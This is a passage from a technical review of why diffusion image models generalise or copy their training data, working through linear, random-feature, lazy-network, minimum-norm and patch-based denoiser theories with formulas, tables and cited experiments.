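- m, for memorisation, is the cosine similarity (ignoring sign) between a generated sample and the closest training example, averaged over z.
- q, for convergence, is the average similarity between the outputs of two models trained on separate sets and given the same z.
- Q, for recovery of the hidden factor, is the similarity between the directions in which the two models' outputs vary most.

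With one training example m is 1, and with many examples, but still far fewer than dimensions, it is about √(2 ln n / n). That is 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 10,000. The decline depends on the number of examples and hardly at all on the dimension. Convergence, by contrast, depends on n/d and increases smoothly. Recovery is zero until n/d passes 1/β², and then

Q = (β²n/d − 1) / (β(1 + βn/d))

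The table gives the values for a weak hidden factor and a strong one, in the limit of many dimensions.

| n/d | Convergence q | Recovery Q, β = 0.25 | Recovery Q, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 0.997 |

With ten examples per dimension and a weak factor, the two models produce almost identical samples, but their leading directions are unrelated to each other and to u. Each output is a sum over d directions, and u is only one of them, so u has little effect on q.

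Each model still generates about the right variance along u, 1.25. But sampling error makes other directions appear to vary more, with variances of up to 1.73, and the direction with the largest variance differs from one training set to the next. The samples may be good enough for most purposes, but a scientist who treated the model's leading direction as a discovery would be misled. The paper shows that q controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension, and Q the largest mismatch along any single direction as recovery becomes complete.

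Q is high in photographs even for small training sets, because a few coarse patterns have so much variance that they show up in any sample. The researchers therefore converted images to waves of different frequencies, rescaled every wave to the same variance and compared the leading patterns of correlation that remained. This corrected measure, Q*, jumped sharply with more data, both in real faces and in faces generated by U-Nets. When they scrambled the positions of the waves in each picture, Q* stayed near zero and q and Q did not change, as expected if Q* detects structure beyond the variances. For real images, though, they plotted the jump against n divided by the image's width rather than by its number of pixels, so the linear theory explains the shape of the transition better than its location.

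### Blends instead of copies

A linear model that has trained to the end, without a penalty, generates samples with the same distribution as

μ̂ + (1/√n) Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ − μ̂)

where μ̂ is the training mean and the gᵢ are independent draws from the standard bell curve. Every sample is a blend of the whole training set. With 1,000 faces, each face typically has a weight of about 0.03, and the weight is negative as often as positive. Even with a single example and no subtraction of the mean, where m is 1, the output is that example multiplied by a random number. More training cannot turn the blend into a copy, because a linear function cannot pull a noisy image towards whichever example is nearest.

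A linear model can therefore overfit badly, but it does so by missing or distorting variance. Merger and Goldt found that copying in their U-Nets faded when n was close to d, which is also where the linear model's test loss levels off, but the linear model's samples showed no comparable copying. The training set size at which copying fades also does not always follow d. When Gu and colleagues shrank their pictures, d fell, but the largest training set that EDM would almost entirely copy grew from about 1,000 pictures to about 8,000.

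Merger and Goldt also measured where U-Nets differ from the best linear denoiser. With more training data, the two became more alike across most noise levels and directions, but less alike in the highest-variance directions at low noise. Non-Gaussian structure, which a linear model cannot represent, should matter most there.

| Finding in trained networks | Linear model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on separate data agree on overall layout | Predicts | Shared mean and covariance, though it underestimates the differences |
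| Small training sets give smoother, more average faces | Predicts | Higher effective noise |
| Error on new data falls and then rises during training | Predicts | Missing variance does its damage late |
| Fully connected networks learn high-variance directions first | Predicts | Accurate for Gaussian data, exaggerated for faces |
| Overfitting begins later with more data | Mimics | No proportionality to n |
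| Similarity to training examples declines with more data | Mimics | Blends grow more diluted, without any copies |
| Wide U-Nets learn most directions together | Cannot express | The theory has no counterpart to many nonlinear channels |
| Networks copy single images, especially duplicates | Cannot express | A duplicate only changes the covariance |
| Networks learn edges, objects and grammar rules | Cannot express | These involve higher-order statistics |

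Nonlinear networks can have the same limits. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that, when n and d are of similar size, their idealised very wide networks also generate only Gaussian data, even though they can represent the empirical score.

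## What two-layer networks explain

A linear model can overfit, but it cannot reproduce individual training examples, and more data hardly delays its overfitting. A wide enough network with one layer of nonlinear hidden units can represent the empirical score, which lets it reproduce those examples, and the time it takes to overfit grows with n. Its training dynamics can still be solved exactly in some cases, especially when only the second layer is trained.

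### Random features at the end of training

A random-feature network multiplies the input by a matrix W of random weights that never change, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, such as tanh, to each result, and combines the results with a trained matrix A:

s(x) = (1/√h) A φ(Wx/√d)

With h hidden units, A has hd entries, so p = hd. The score is nonlinear in x but linear in A, the trained weights, so the training loss is quadratic in A and its minimum has a formula.

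George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, used this to calculate the errors at the end of training. Their data are Gaussian, with equal variance in all directions of either the full space or a smaller subspace. They train a separate network for each diffusion time, with a small penalty on the weights, and let n, d and h grow in fixed proportion. The test error is the squared distance between the learned score and the population score.

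If each training example comes with unlimited noise draws, the test error is small when the number of hidden units h is far below the number of examples n, and it rises steeply near h = n. When h is far above n, the training loss is small but the test error is high, because the learned score is close to the empirical score. At h = n the network has exactly one trained parameter for each number in the training set, so the result supports the intuition that copying requires enough parameters to store the data.

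The formulas also cover training that reuses the same noise. With a single fixed draw per example, training is ordinary regression on n inputs. The test error peaks at h = n and falls again in wider networks, and at low noise it is at least a hundred times smaller than with unlimited draws. More draws reduce the test error when h is below n, where the network cannot fit the sample, and increase it when h is above n. Developers normally draw fresh noise on every pass through the data, so the number of draws per example grows during training, and an overparameterised network gradually moves into the harmful case of many draws.

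George and colleagues tested this with a U-Net trained for many epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The share of copies rose when they used fewer pictures or a larger network. In the overparameterised networks, it also rose when they used more noise draws per picture.

Their copying test for the random-feature network itself is weaker evidence. They added moderate noise to a training example, started the sampler there, and checked whether it returned to that example, repeating this with 50 noise draws per example. It often returned when n was below h, and never when n was above h. But sampling normally starts from pure noise, and this test doesn't show that a sampler started that way would ever come near a training example.

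### From eigenvalues to training times

Bonnaire and colleagues took the same network and the same kind of data and solved the whole course of training, starting from A = 0 with extremely small steps. Everything depends on one h × h matrix, U. Its entry for two hidden units is the average product of their outputs over all noisy versions of the training examples, so it measures how strongly the two units respond together. Along each eigenvector of U, the remaining distance to the end of training shrinks as

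exp(−2σ²λ(d/h)τ)

where λ is the eigenvalue. A direction with a large eigenvalue settles early and one with a small eigenvalue settles late, over a time of order h/(dσ²λ). To find the training times, we need the eigenvalues.

In high dimensions, a hidden unit's output behaves like a linear function of the input plus a part that looks random. Some of the random-looking part is the same for all noisy versions of one training example, and the rest changes with the noise. Let v² and s² be the variances of these two parts. The eigenvalues of U then fall into three groups, if h is larger than n and n is much larger than d:

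- d eigenvalues of order h/d, which come from the linear part
- n eigenvalues between s² + v²(√(h/n) − 1)² and s² + v²(√(h/n) + 1)², which come from the individual training examples
- h − n − d eigenvalues equal to s², which have no effect on either the training loss or the test loss

The population score of Gaussian data is linear, so the network learns it through the large eigenvalues. Putting h/d into the formula for the settling time gives the generalisation time, which is of order 1/σ² and depends on neither n nor h. During this stage, the training and test losses fall together.

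The second group produces the overfitting. Each training example leaves its own pattern across the hidden units, a list of h nearly random numbers with variance v². The squared length of that list is about hv². The example has a weight of 1/n in the average that defines U, so its eigenvalue is about hv²/n. The lower edge of the group gives the same answer when h is much larger than n, since (√(h/n) − 1)² is then close to h/n. The time to fit the examples is therefore

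τ_mem ≈ h / (dσ² · hv²/n) = n / (dσ²v²)

The width cancels, and the time is proportional to n. More data delays overfitting because each example contributes less to the average loss, as in the earlier calculation for plain gradient descent.

The main simulations used h = 64d, a diffusion time of 0.1 and the tanh function, for which v² and s² are both about 0.014. The linear part then takes a time of about 20 to learn, whatever the size of the training set. The lower edge of the second group gives these times for the rest:

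| Training examples per dimension, n/d | τ_mem |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 2,600 |
| 8 | about 5,900 |
| 16 | about 13,000 |
| 32 | about 22,000 |

Eight times as much data delays the fit by a factor of about 8.6, although h is only twice n in the last row. In simulations with 100 dimensions, the loss curves for different n separated at times that matched the formula.

In the theory, neither τ_gen nor τ_mem depends on the network's width, so their ratio doesn't either. In the U-Nets that Bonnaire and colleagues trained on portraits, doubling the width halved both τ_gen and τ_mem, which left the ratio unchanged. The theory therefore explains how long the useful period lasts relative to the time it takes to learn, but not the speed of either stage.

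The theorem concerns the loss, so it explains why the error on held-back portraits eventually rose. It does not show whether a sampler that uses the overfitted score returns training examples, so it does not explain why the model later produced copies.

### Three denoisers in one training run

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues answer that question for very wide networks in the lazy regime, where each weight moves so little during training that the hidden units keep responding to inputs as they did at the start. The data need not be Gaussian, but they must fill many dimensions fairly evenly, and n must grow in proportion to d. As before, each noise level has its own network.

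At a typical new input, the network behaves like a different denoiser in each of three periods. The last column gives the average squared error per dimension in predicting the noise, for data with variance 1 at the noise level used earlier (σ² = 0.01, α² = 0.99). Always predicting zero noise gives an error of 1.

| Training time | Denoiser's output for a new noisy input | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
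| About d | The input, shrunk according to the sample covariance | Lowest |
| A higher power of d | The mean of the data | 99 |
| Longer than any power of d | The nearest training example | 198 |

The error doubles at the end because the denoiser returns an unrelated training example instead of the mean. The mean is zero here, so returning it gives an error as long as the clean example. Returning an unrelated training example adds a second error of the same length, almost at right angles to the first, so the squared errors add up.

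The second period is surprising because the training loss is close to zero. The network can be written as a linear function plus a separate correction near each training example. At first the corrections are small, and the linear part has to account for both the data and the noise, so it learns the covariance. Later, the corrections account for where each training example lies, so the only variation left for the linear part is the noise, and the best linear function for pure noise removes everything.

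A formula for the linear part shows the change. In a direction where the training examples have variance v, the slope of the score is approximately

−1 / (σ² + κ + α²v κ/(κ + c))

where κ = d/τ and c measures how strongly the network can form the corrections. (The formula is exact for a network with a penalty of strength κ, which has nearly the same effect as stopping at time d/κ.) Take v = 1 and the noise level above, so that the correct slope is −1. Without corrections, c is zero and the slope settles at −1. With c = 0.08, which corresponds to one of the kernels that Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues use, the slope is about −0.5 at τ = d, −1.5 at 10d, −7.7 at 100d and −43 at 1,000d. In the linear models, this kind of overfitting happened only in directions without training variance. Here it happens in every direction.

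The corrections have almost no effect on sampling. They act only where the overlap with a training example, ⟨x, xᵢ⟩/d, is close to that of a noisy version of the example, which points in nearly the same direction as the example itself. A path from pure noise stays almost perpendicular to every training example, with an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The sampler therefore uses only the linear part and generates only Gaussian data. This is why George and colleagues' test can detect a strong pull towards the training examples in a network even if sampling from pure noise would rarely, if ever, reach them.

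The proof covers training times up to about d^(7/6), which includes the start of overfitting but not the whole second period. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues expect the result to hold for longer. If it does, a network trained far into the second period at every noise level will generate samples that shrink towards the mean of the data. These samples will not be copies, but they will have very little fidelity. EDM and EDM2 still produced good images after they had begun to overfit, so the theory explains at best part of how networks overfit without copying.

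It also exaggerates the delay. The corrections form in a time of order n, as in the random-feature result, but the network reaches the empirical score only after a time longer than any power of d. The U-Nets and larger image networks began to copy much sooner after they overfitted. Real networks must have something that lazy networks lack, which makes both copying and generalisation easier.

### What fixed features and Gaussian data leave out

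In Bonnaire and colleagues' theory, generalising means learning a linear function. The population score of their Gaussian data is −x, so the nonlinear part of the network can only fit the sample. Photographs have a nonlinear population score, so a network that generates good ones must learn edges and shapes before it fits the individual examples. We can't determine from a theorem about Gaussian data whether it has time to do so.

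The lazy-regime result allows other data but reaches the same limit, because a network with fixed features needs very many examples to learn nonlinear patterns. In supervised learning, such a network needs about d² examples to learn quadratic functions and d³ to learn cubic ones. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues expect something similar in diffusion models. For CIFAR-10 pictures, d² is about 9.4 million, far more than the 50,000 pictures in the training set. Yet Bardone and colleagues' U-Net learned higher-order correlations early in training.

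Fixed features of this kind also ignore how the pixels are arranged. The random first layer has no preferred directions, and the lazy network compares images only through their inner products, which stay the same if we rearrange the pixels of every image in the same way. So neither theory can explain why Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network did worse on faces with rearranged pixels.

Both theories also use a separate network for each noise level. Practical models share one network across all noise levels, and in Farghly and colleagues' linear example this sharing was enough to prevent a perfect fit.

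### The smallest weights that fit

If both layers can learn, the network can place its hidden units where they help most, and the loss is no longer quadratic in the weights. In *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?*, Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023) ask which function the network computes if it fits its training data perfectly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, which avoids having to follow the training. Training with a vanishingly small penalty on the weights would favour this solution. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

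Such a solution exists because the researchers use a fixed set of noise draws for each example. At low noise, the noisy versions of different examples form separate clouds, and many functions map every point in each cloud to the example it came from. With one-dimensional data, the function with the smallest weights is the one whose slope changes least in total. "Simple" here means having little total curvature, as it does for Chen.

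That function is constant across each cloud and a straight line between clouds. In the example with training points at −1 and +1, let kσ be the distance from a training point to the edge of its cloud. The denoiser returns −1 or +1 inside or beyond the clouds, and between them it returns

D(x, σ) = x / (1 − kσ)

With 100 noise draws per example, k is typically about 2.5. At σ = 0.1 and x = 0.2, this denoiser returns 0.27, the right denoiser for uniform data returns 0.20, and the copying denoiser returns 1.00. Zeno and colleagues prove that if the true density is positive everywhere between the outermost training points, then at low enough noise the smallest-weight denoiser always has lower error on new data than the copying denoiser.

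The sampler's path follows from the same formula. Suppose we train one such network for each noise level, with the same k. A path that is inside a cloud stays there as the cloud shrinks, and ends at the training point. A path that is between the clouds stays between them. Its equation, dx/dσ = (x − D)/σ, has the solution

x = D₀(1 − kσ)

where D₀ is the denoiser's output at the start. The output then never changes, and the path ends at D₀. From x = 0.2 at σ = 0.1, the sampler ends at 0.27, a new point. Paths that start between −0.75 and 0.75 at that noise level fill the whole interval between the two training points, and the others end in copies.

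The same reasoning shows how samples can combine training examples in higher dimensions. Zeno and colleagues prove that if one training point is at the origin and the others lie on rays from it, with obtuse angles between the rays, the denoiser is a sum of one-dimensional functions, one along each ray. In the borderline case of three training points x₁, x₂ and x₃ with a right angle at x₁, the sampler moves independently along the two edges that meet at x₁.

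- If it ends in a cloud along both edges, the result is one of the three training points or the fourth corner of the rectangle, x₂ + x₃ − x₁.
- If it ends in a cloud along one edge and between clouds along the other, the result is on a side of the rectangle.
- If it ends between clouds along both, the result is inside the rectangle.

Any movement out of the plane of the three points shrinks to zero as the noise does. So a sampler can end at a training example, at a sum of training examples or on a surface between them, even though the network fits every noisy training input perfectly.

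New samples of this kind may not be good. If the training examples are photographs, the fourth corner is the sum of two pictures minus a third, and points inside the rectangle are blends. These samples match the true distribution only if the real data also lie on flat surfaces between the examples.

The exact results also don't cover the most typical arrangement in high dimensions. Three independent examples with similar variances are about equally far apart there, so they form a triangle with angles near 60 degrees. The researchers conjecture that for triangles and larger sets with only acute angles, the denoiser again consists of straight pieces, now lined up with the faces of the shape instead of its edges. They proved this for the equilateral triangle. They also trained networks on three points in the plane, with 100 noise draws for each, and these matched the predictions for both kinds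 of triangle.

Fresh noise weakens the theory only slowly. As the number of draws M increases, k grows only as √(2 ln M), so a million draws per example still give a k of about 4.9. Zeno and colleagues found that networks trained on four points with fresh noise and with fixed noise learned practically the same function, which was much less steep than the copying denoiser. But the theory applies only where the clouds are separate. In the two-point example with k = 2.5, they overlap above σ = 0.4, so the theory doesn't cover the earlier part of sampling, which determines where a path enters the low-noise region.

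### Large steps and sharp minima

A penalty on the weights favours gentle functions, and a high learning rate may do the same. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature C, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηC, where η is the learning rate. If η is larger than 2/C, the error grows with every step, so training can settle only at minima whose largest curvature is below 2/η.

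Wu, Marion, Biau and Boyer (2025) apply this argument to denoising score matching. At low noise, the empirical score changes very rapidly between training examples, so the minimum where the network fits it is sharp. Training with large steps keeps the network from settling there. For ReLU networks, this argument connects directly to the smallest-weight solution, since Zeno and colleagues cite work showing that the minima where stochastic gradient descent can stay must have a low weight cost.

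In the two-point example at σ = 0.1, the slope of the copying denoiser tanh(x/σ²) rises from 0 to 100 and falls back again, a total change of 200. The total is 2.7 for the smallest-weight denoiser with k = 2.5, and about 2 for the right denoiser for uniform data. The copying denoiser's total grows as 1/σ², so any fixed learning rate should rule out that denoiser at low enough noise.

This argument predicts a permanent barrier to copying, but in image networks copying is only delayed, and higher learning rates shortened the delay in Marion and Wu's experiments. A sampler can produce recognisable copies without an exact empirical score, so a barrier that stops the network just short of the minimum might make little difference to the images.

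Large steps also can't be necessary for the delay, because the overfitting time is still proportional to n in the random-feature theory, where the learning rate goes to zero. Bonnaire and colleagues argue more generally that neither the learning rate nor the architecture can be the core cause of the change from copying to generalising, because the change still depends on n when both are present. This is a good reason to treat the learning rate as an additional influence, but it doesn't show that its effect is small.

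### Stored examples and shared patterns

The weight-based accounts describe the function the network computes, while *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2026) examines what the two layers contain. For a ReLU network with two trained layers at a single noise level, it proves that copying and generalising correspond to different kinds of weights.

A network that copies stores the training examples themselves in its weights. For example, a hidden unit's incoming weights might match one photograph and its outgoing weights reproduce it. A noisy version of that photograph then activates the unit strongly, and the network outputs the stored photograph. In a network that generalises, the weights hold statistics that many nearby examples share, so an input activates several units and the output combines them. If the data are unbalanced, the network can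 store some examples while learning shared statistics for others. This fits the finding that deployed models mostly produce new images but copy images that appear many times in their training data.

In this account, a simple solution reuses a few local patterns instead of keeping a separate entry for each example. Unlike the random-feature theory, the account lets the hidden units change to suit the data. It also predicts that copied images will produce spiky activity, concentrated in very few units, while new images will produce balanced activity spread over many. Researchers can check this inside a large model, even though the function the model computes is too complicated to write down.

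The researchers found this difference in real diffusion models. They could also edit new images by changing the models' internal activity during generation, but this failed for copied images, as one would expect if a copied image comes from a single stored entry with no separate parts to adjust.

The editing test is stronger evidence than the difference in activity alone, because researchers change the representation and observe the effect on the image. It shows how a trained model produces copies and new images, but not why training led to one kind of weights or the other. Balanced activity could cause a model to generalise, or it could result from the model learning the shared structure for some other reason. To tell these apart, researchers would have to push a network towards balanced activity during training, while keeping the data and number of steps the same, and see whether copying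 starts later.

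## The roles of network architecture and data geometry

The two-layer theories treat a picture as an unordered list of numbers. Image networks depend on the order, since they remove noise much less well from faces with rearranged pixels. To find out what the networks rely on, researchers have compared trained networks with the perfect-fit denoiser and tried to find a formula for the difference.

### Where networks depart from the perfect fit

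Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, tested four networks trained on CIFAR-10, including convolutional networks and transformers. They added noise to training pictures at 150 noise levels (σ) from 0.01 to 100, and compared each network's output with that of the perfect-fit denoiser. The outputs nearly agreed at low and high noise, where all good denoisers behave alike. They differed substantially for σ between about 0.3 and 10, and most at about 3. In that range the networks all made similar errors, although their designs and training differed.

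Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, asked which of these errors make the generated pictures new. Flow matching mixes picture and noise in changing proportions, and a mixture with a share a of picture corresponds to σ = (1 − a)/a. They built a hybrid sampler that follows the exact empirical solution at first and switches to a trained network at a chosen noise level. Its pictures were as new as the network's own when it switched at σ = 4, but switching at σ = 1.5 gave almost the same training pictures as the exact solution, because the path was already committed by then.

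They conclude that generalisation arises early in sampling. The early errors are necessary but not sufficient. A sampler that followed the network at high noise and then switched to the exact solution would still end at a training picture, because almost every path of the exact solution does. To generalise, the network must also depart from the exact solution at low noise, on intermediate images that no longer resemble noisy training pictures.

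The same researchers tested Vastola's proposal that randomness in the training target causes generalisation. Each training step uses one example as the target instead of the weighted average that defines the exact solution. For CIFAR-10, however, the exact solution points almost entirely towards a single example once σ is below about 4, so the random and exact targets nearly coincide. Bertrand and colleagues then trained networks on targets averaged over up to 1,000 examples, which removes much of the remaining randomness. The FID improved slightly, so this randomness probably does not cause the networks to generalise.

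### A denoiser made of patches

Niedoba and colleagues also measured how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel. Half of the total effect came from a 3 × 3 patch around the output pixel at σ = 0.03, and from a 13 × 13 patch at σ = 30. The perfect-fit denoiser has no such locality, because its weights depend on the distance between whole pictures.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out the best possible denoiser under this restriction. Suppose the denoiser must compute pixel u from a small window W around it. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then the average of that pixel over the training pictures, weighted by how well each picture matches the noisy one inside the window:

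Dᵤ(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x, u) xᵢ(u)

wᵢ(x, u) = exp(−‖x_W − xᵢ,W‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x_W − xⱼ,W‖²/2σ²)

This is the perfect-fit denoiser, except that distance is measured over the window instead of the whole picture, so different parts of a generated picture can follow different training pictures.

A second restriction on convolutional networks is that they apply the same filters everywhere, so if the input shifts sideways, the output shifts with it. This property, called translation equivariance, adds very little novelty on its own. The best equivariant denoiser treats every shifted copy of a training picture as another training example, so its sampler returns shifted training pictures.

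The two restrictions together allow much more. The sum now runs over every patch of the right size, from every position in every training picture, and the denoiser returns a weighted average of the patches' centre pixels. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the sampler settles down, each pixel of the finished picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call such a picture a patch mosaic. (Most real networks pad the edges of a picture with zeros, which reveals how far a pixel is from the edge, so the version they tested matches edge patches only with other edge patches.)

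The smallest example has two training pictures, one all black (every pixel −1) and one all white (every pixel +1). With a 3 × 3 window, the formula reduces to

Dᵤ(x, σ) = tanh(Sᵤ/σ²)

where Sᵤ is the sum of the nine noisy values in the window. The perfect-fit denoiser has the same form, but sums over the whole picture, so every pixel gets the same colour. With the small window, each pixel ends up with the majority colour of its own window. Many pictures satisfy this condition. In a picture 32 pixels wide, for instance, we can divide the columns into 16 neighbouring pairs and colour each pair black or white as we like, which already gives 65,536 valid pictures from two training examples.

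### How well the patches match real networks

Kamb and Ganguli compared this denoiser with two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets, on four collections of small pictures. They adjusted the window size at each noise level to fit the networks and took everything else in the formula from the training pictures. Starting from the same noise, the formula and the networks produced closely matching pictures, with a median r² of about 0.9 or higher (1 is a perfect match).

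The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves. Late in sampling, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so nothing ensures that the whole picture has the right number of legs.

Faces were a partial exception, because the local formula without translation equivariance fitted the U-Net better. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same places throughout the face dataset, and the U-Net can use the whole image to determine a pixel's position. The ResNet could use at most a 17 × 17 region, and the faces it generated were less well structured.

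Many diffusion models also contain self-attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. For a public U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77. The empirical score, which can only return training pictures, reached 0.48 on the same test, so some of the agreement probably comes from overall brightness and layout, which the starting noise determines. In many cases, the network seemed to turn the formula's patchwork into a coherent object.

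Niedoba and colleagues built a related denoiser that averages overlapping patches and takes each patch only from its original position. They tested it against transformers as well as convolutional networks. The average SSCD similarity between its pictures and the networks' was 0.55, compared with 0.34 for both the perfect-fit denoiser and the Gaussian denoiser. Its pictures had obvious flaws, however, because small errors in the middle of sampling built up.

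Their measurements also suggest why training does little to discourage local denoising. At low noise, a small patch of a noisy training picture is enough to identify the original, and at high noise all the training pictures have nearly equal weight. A local denoiser therefore has almost the same loss as the perfect fit over much of the noise range. But during sampling, patches in different places can match different training pictures, and the two denoisers produce very different results.

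A fixed limit on the window can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional U-Nets in earlier experiments eventually copied small training sets. When a network's layers can combine information from the whole image, locality is only a bias, and enough training can overcome it.

### Locality from the network or from the pictures

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from the training images rather than from the more obvious source, the small filters in convolutional networks. They found that a U-Net, a transformer and the best linear denoiser had almost identical patterns of sensitivity when trained on the same data, even though the linear denoiser has no built-in preference for nearby pixels.

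In a row of pixels, for example, the covariance can account for both locality and its dependence on noise. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation falls by the same factor with every further pixel. The best linear estimate of a pixel is a weighted sum of all the noisy pixels, with weights that shrink by a constant factor with each pixel of distance. At σ = 0.1, the adjacent pixel has only 8 per cent of the central pixel's weight. The weights take about 7 pixels to fall to a tenth of the central one at σ = 1, and about 19 at σ = 3. Nearby pixels are more useful because they are more strongly correlated with the central one, and averaging over more pixels helps when there is more noise.

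The pattern changes with the data. On centred portraits, Lukoianov and colleagues found the outline of a face in the trained network's sensitivity. When they added an artificial W-shaped correlation to a dataset, a network trained on it became sensitive to pixels in that shape. This is stronger evidence of the data's influence than the similarity between architectures, because it tests the effect of changing the data. A plain linear denoiser also matched trained networks better than earlier formulas that modified the perfect-fit denoiser. Lukoianov and colleagues got the best match by replacing the square windows in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with sensitivity patterns calculated from the data.

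The architecture still affects how well a network can learn such a pattern, as the poor results with rearranged faces show. The correlations explain which pixels a good denoiser should use, but they can't explain by themselves why the network doesn't copy, because a training set has the same covariance whether or not the network later memorises it. Something else, such as the early learning of pairwise correlations, must cause the network to learn a good denoiser before it learns to recognise individual pictures.

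### Waves that follow the contours

Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe the preference differently, by examining how a denoiser responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of these responses. Its entry for two pixels is the change in the first output pixel per unit change in the second input pixel. Their networks have no additive constants, so the output is exactly J(x)x. The Jacobian is also nearly symmetric, which means that it has perpendicular eigenvectors eₖ with eigenvalues λₖ, and

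D(x) ≈ Σₖ λₖ ⟨x, eₖ⟩ eₖ

The network splits the noisy picture into components along the eigenvectors, multiplies each component by its eigenvalue and adds up the results. It keeps components with eigenvalues near 1 and removes those with eigenvalues near 0. The Gaussian denoiser works similarly, but it uses the same eigenvectors for every picture, while the network's depend on the picture.

For the optimal denoiser, the Jacobian equals the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by σ². The mean squared error is σ² times the average sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. A good denoiser therefore keeps only the components needed to preserve the image.

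In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the eigenvectors looked like waves that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. Eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues had finer waves. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

They then tested the network on artificial pictures for which such waves are known to be nearly the best choice. These pictures consist of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, with a number α that measures the smoothness. As the noise falls, the lowest achievable error shrinks in proportion to

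σ^(2α/(α + 1))

For α = 4, halving σ reduces the error by a factor of about 3. The trained networks' errors fell at close to the best possible rate for each value of α tested.

Next they used data for which the waves are the wrong choice. Each picture showed a disc on a plain background, and only five numbers varied: the disc's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the background's brightness. At low noise, the right denoiser should keep five components of the 6,400-pixel picture and remove the rest, for an error of about 5σ². The network trained on 100,000 pictures, far more than five numbers would seem to require. It kept the five correct components, but it also kept extra waves along the edge of the disc and in the background. The number of extra waves grew as the noise fell, so the error shrank more slowly than it should have.

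For the network trained on faces with rearranged pixels, the researchers put the eigenvectors' pixels back in their original order. They again saw waves that followed the face, but the waves were noisier and less well aligned with it. The network had therefore learned some of the faces' geometry from the data, even though the order of the pixels didn't suit its filters.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues don't define these bases precisely. They suspect that the convolutions produce the waves and that the nonlinear units adapt them to the contours. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the first part for convolutional networks, but finds that the transformer architecture doesn't appear to produce such waves. Since transformers trained on CIFAR-10 often generate the same pictures as convolutional networks, generalisation can't always require the waves.

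### How much information copying takes

Patch denoisers raise the question of how large a window can be before the denoiser starts to copy. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) answer it for a broader class of models in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*. In these models, the denoiser computes each pixel from a restricted observation C of the noisy picture, which can be a window or any other partial or degraded version of the picture. The denoiser calculates how likely each training example is to have produced C, then averages the examples' values for that pixel, weighted by that likelihood.

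To single out one of n equally likely examples takes ln n units of information. Let I be the mutual information between C and the clean picture, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. When n is large and C has many dimensions, the remaining uncertainty (entropy) about which training example it came from is

ln n − I if I is less than ln n, and 0 otherwise

If I exceeds ln n, the observation picks out a single example and the denoiser copies that example's pixel. If I is smaller, many examples remain plausible and the denoiser averages over them.

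A simple calculation gives a feeling for the sizes involved. Suppose the pixels are independent, with Gaussian values of variance 1. Each noisy pixel then supplies ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²) units of information. With 50,000 training pictures, ln n is 10.8, and copying begins at these window sizes:

| Noise level σ | Information per pixel | Pixels needed to copy | Width of a square window |
|---|---|---|---|
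| 3 | 0.053 | 205 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 31 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 9 | 3 |

Both the critical window and the sensitive region of a trained network shrink as the noise falls. Real pixels are correlated, so each one adds less new information and the critical windows are larger than they would be if pixels were independent. Ten times as many training pictures would widen the window by only about 10 per cent. A denoiser that used all 1,024 pixels at σ = 1 would have about 355 units of information and would need e³⁵⁵, or roughly 10¹⁵⁴, training pictures to avoid copying. Under this theory, a model that restricts its information can generalise from a feasible number of pictures, unlike the perfect-fit denoiser.

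Hunt and colleagues checked the predicted transition by calculating the remaining uncertainty for 5 × 5 windows. For two kinds of artificial data, where they could also calculate I, the uncertainty followed the formula. For CIFAR-10 and portraits, the results were consistent with an upper limit on I based on the covariance, but this is a weaker test because they couldn't calculate I itself. In a separate test, at σ = 1, a window 7 pixels wide gave the best result. A window of 15 restored a training picture perfectly but a new one badly, while a window of 5 was too small to denoise either well.

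The best window is therefore close to the largest one that avoids copying, but it also has to be large enough to include the correlations useful for denoising. For pictures that have the same statistics at every magnification, Hunt and colleagues find that the two requirements remain compatible as pictures get larger, without more training data. Real pictures depart from this slightly, so ln n has to grow as the picture's width to the power ε, which is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If 50,000 pictures are just enough at a width of 32 pixels, a width of 1,024 would take about 4 million pictures with ε = 0.1, and about 20 trillion with ε = 0.3.

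The researchers also compared local models with trained U-Nets and transformers on four datasets. Agreement peaked at an r² of about 0.9 after about 10 to 30 epochs, then slowly declined. This extends Kamb and Ganguli's result to networks with attention, but only for the early part of training. Later, the networks may be learning long-range structure, relying more on their own training examples, or both, and a falling r² is consistent with any of these.

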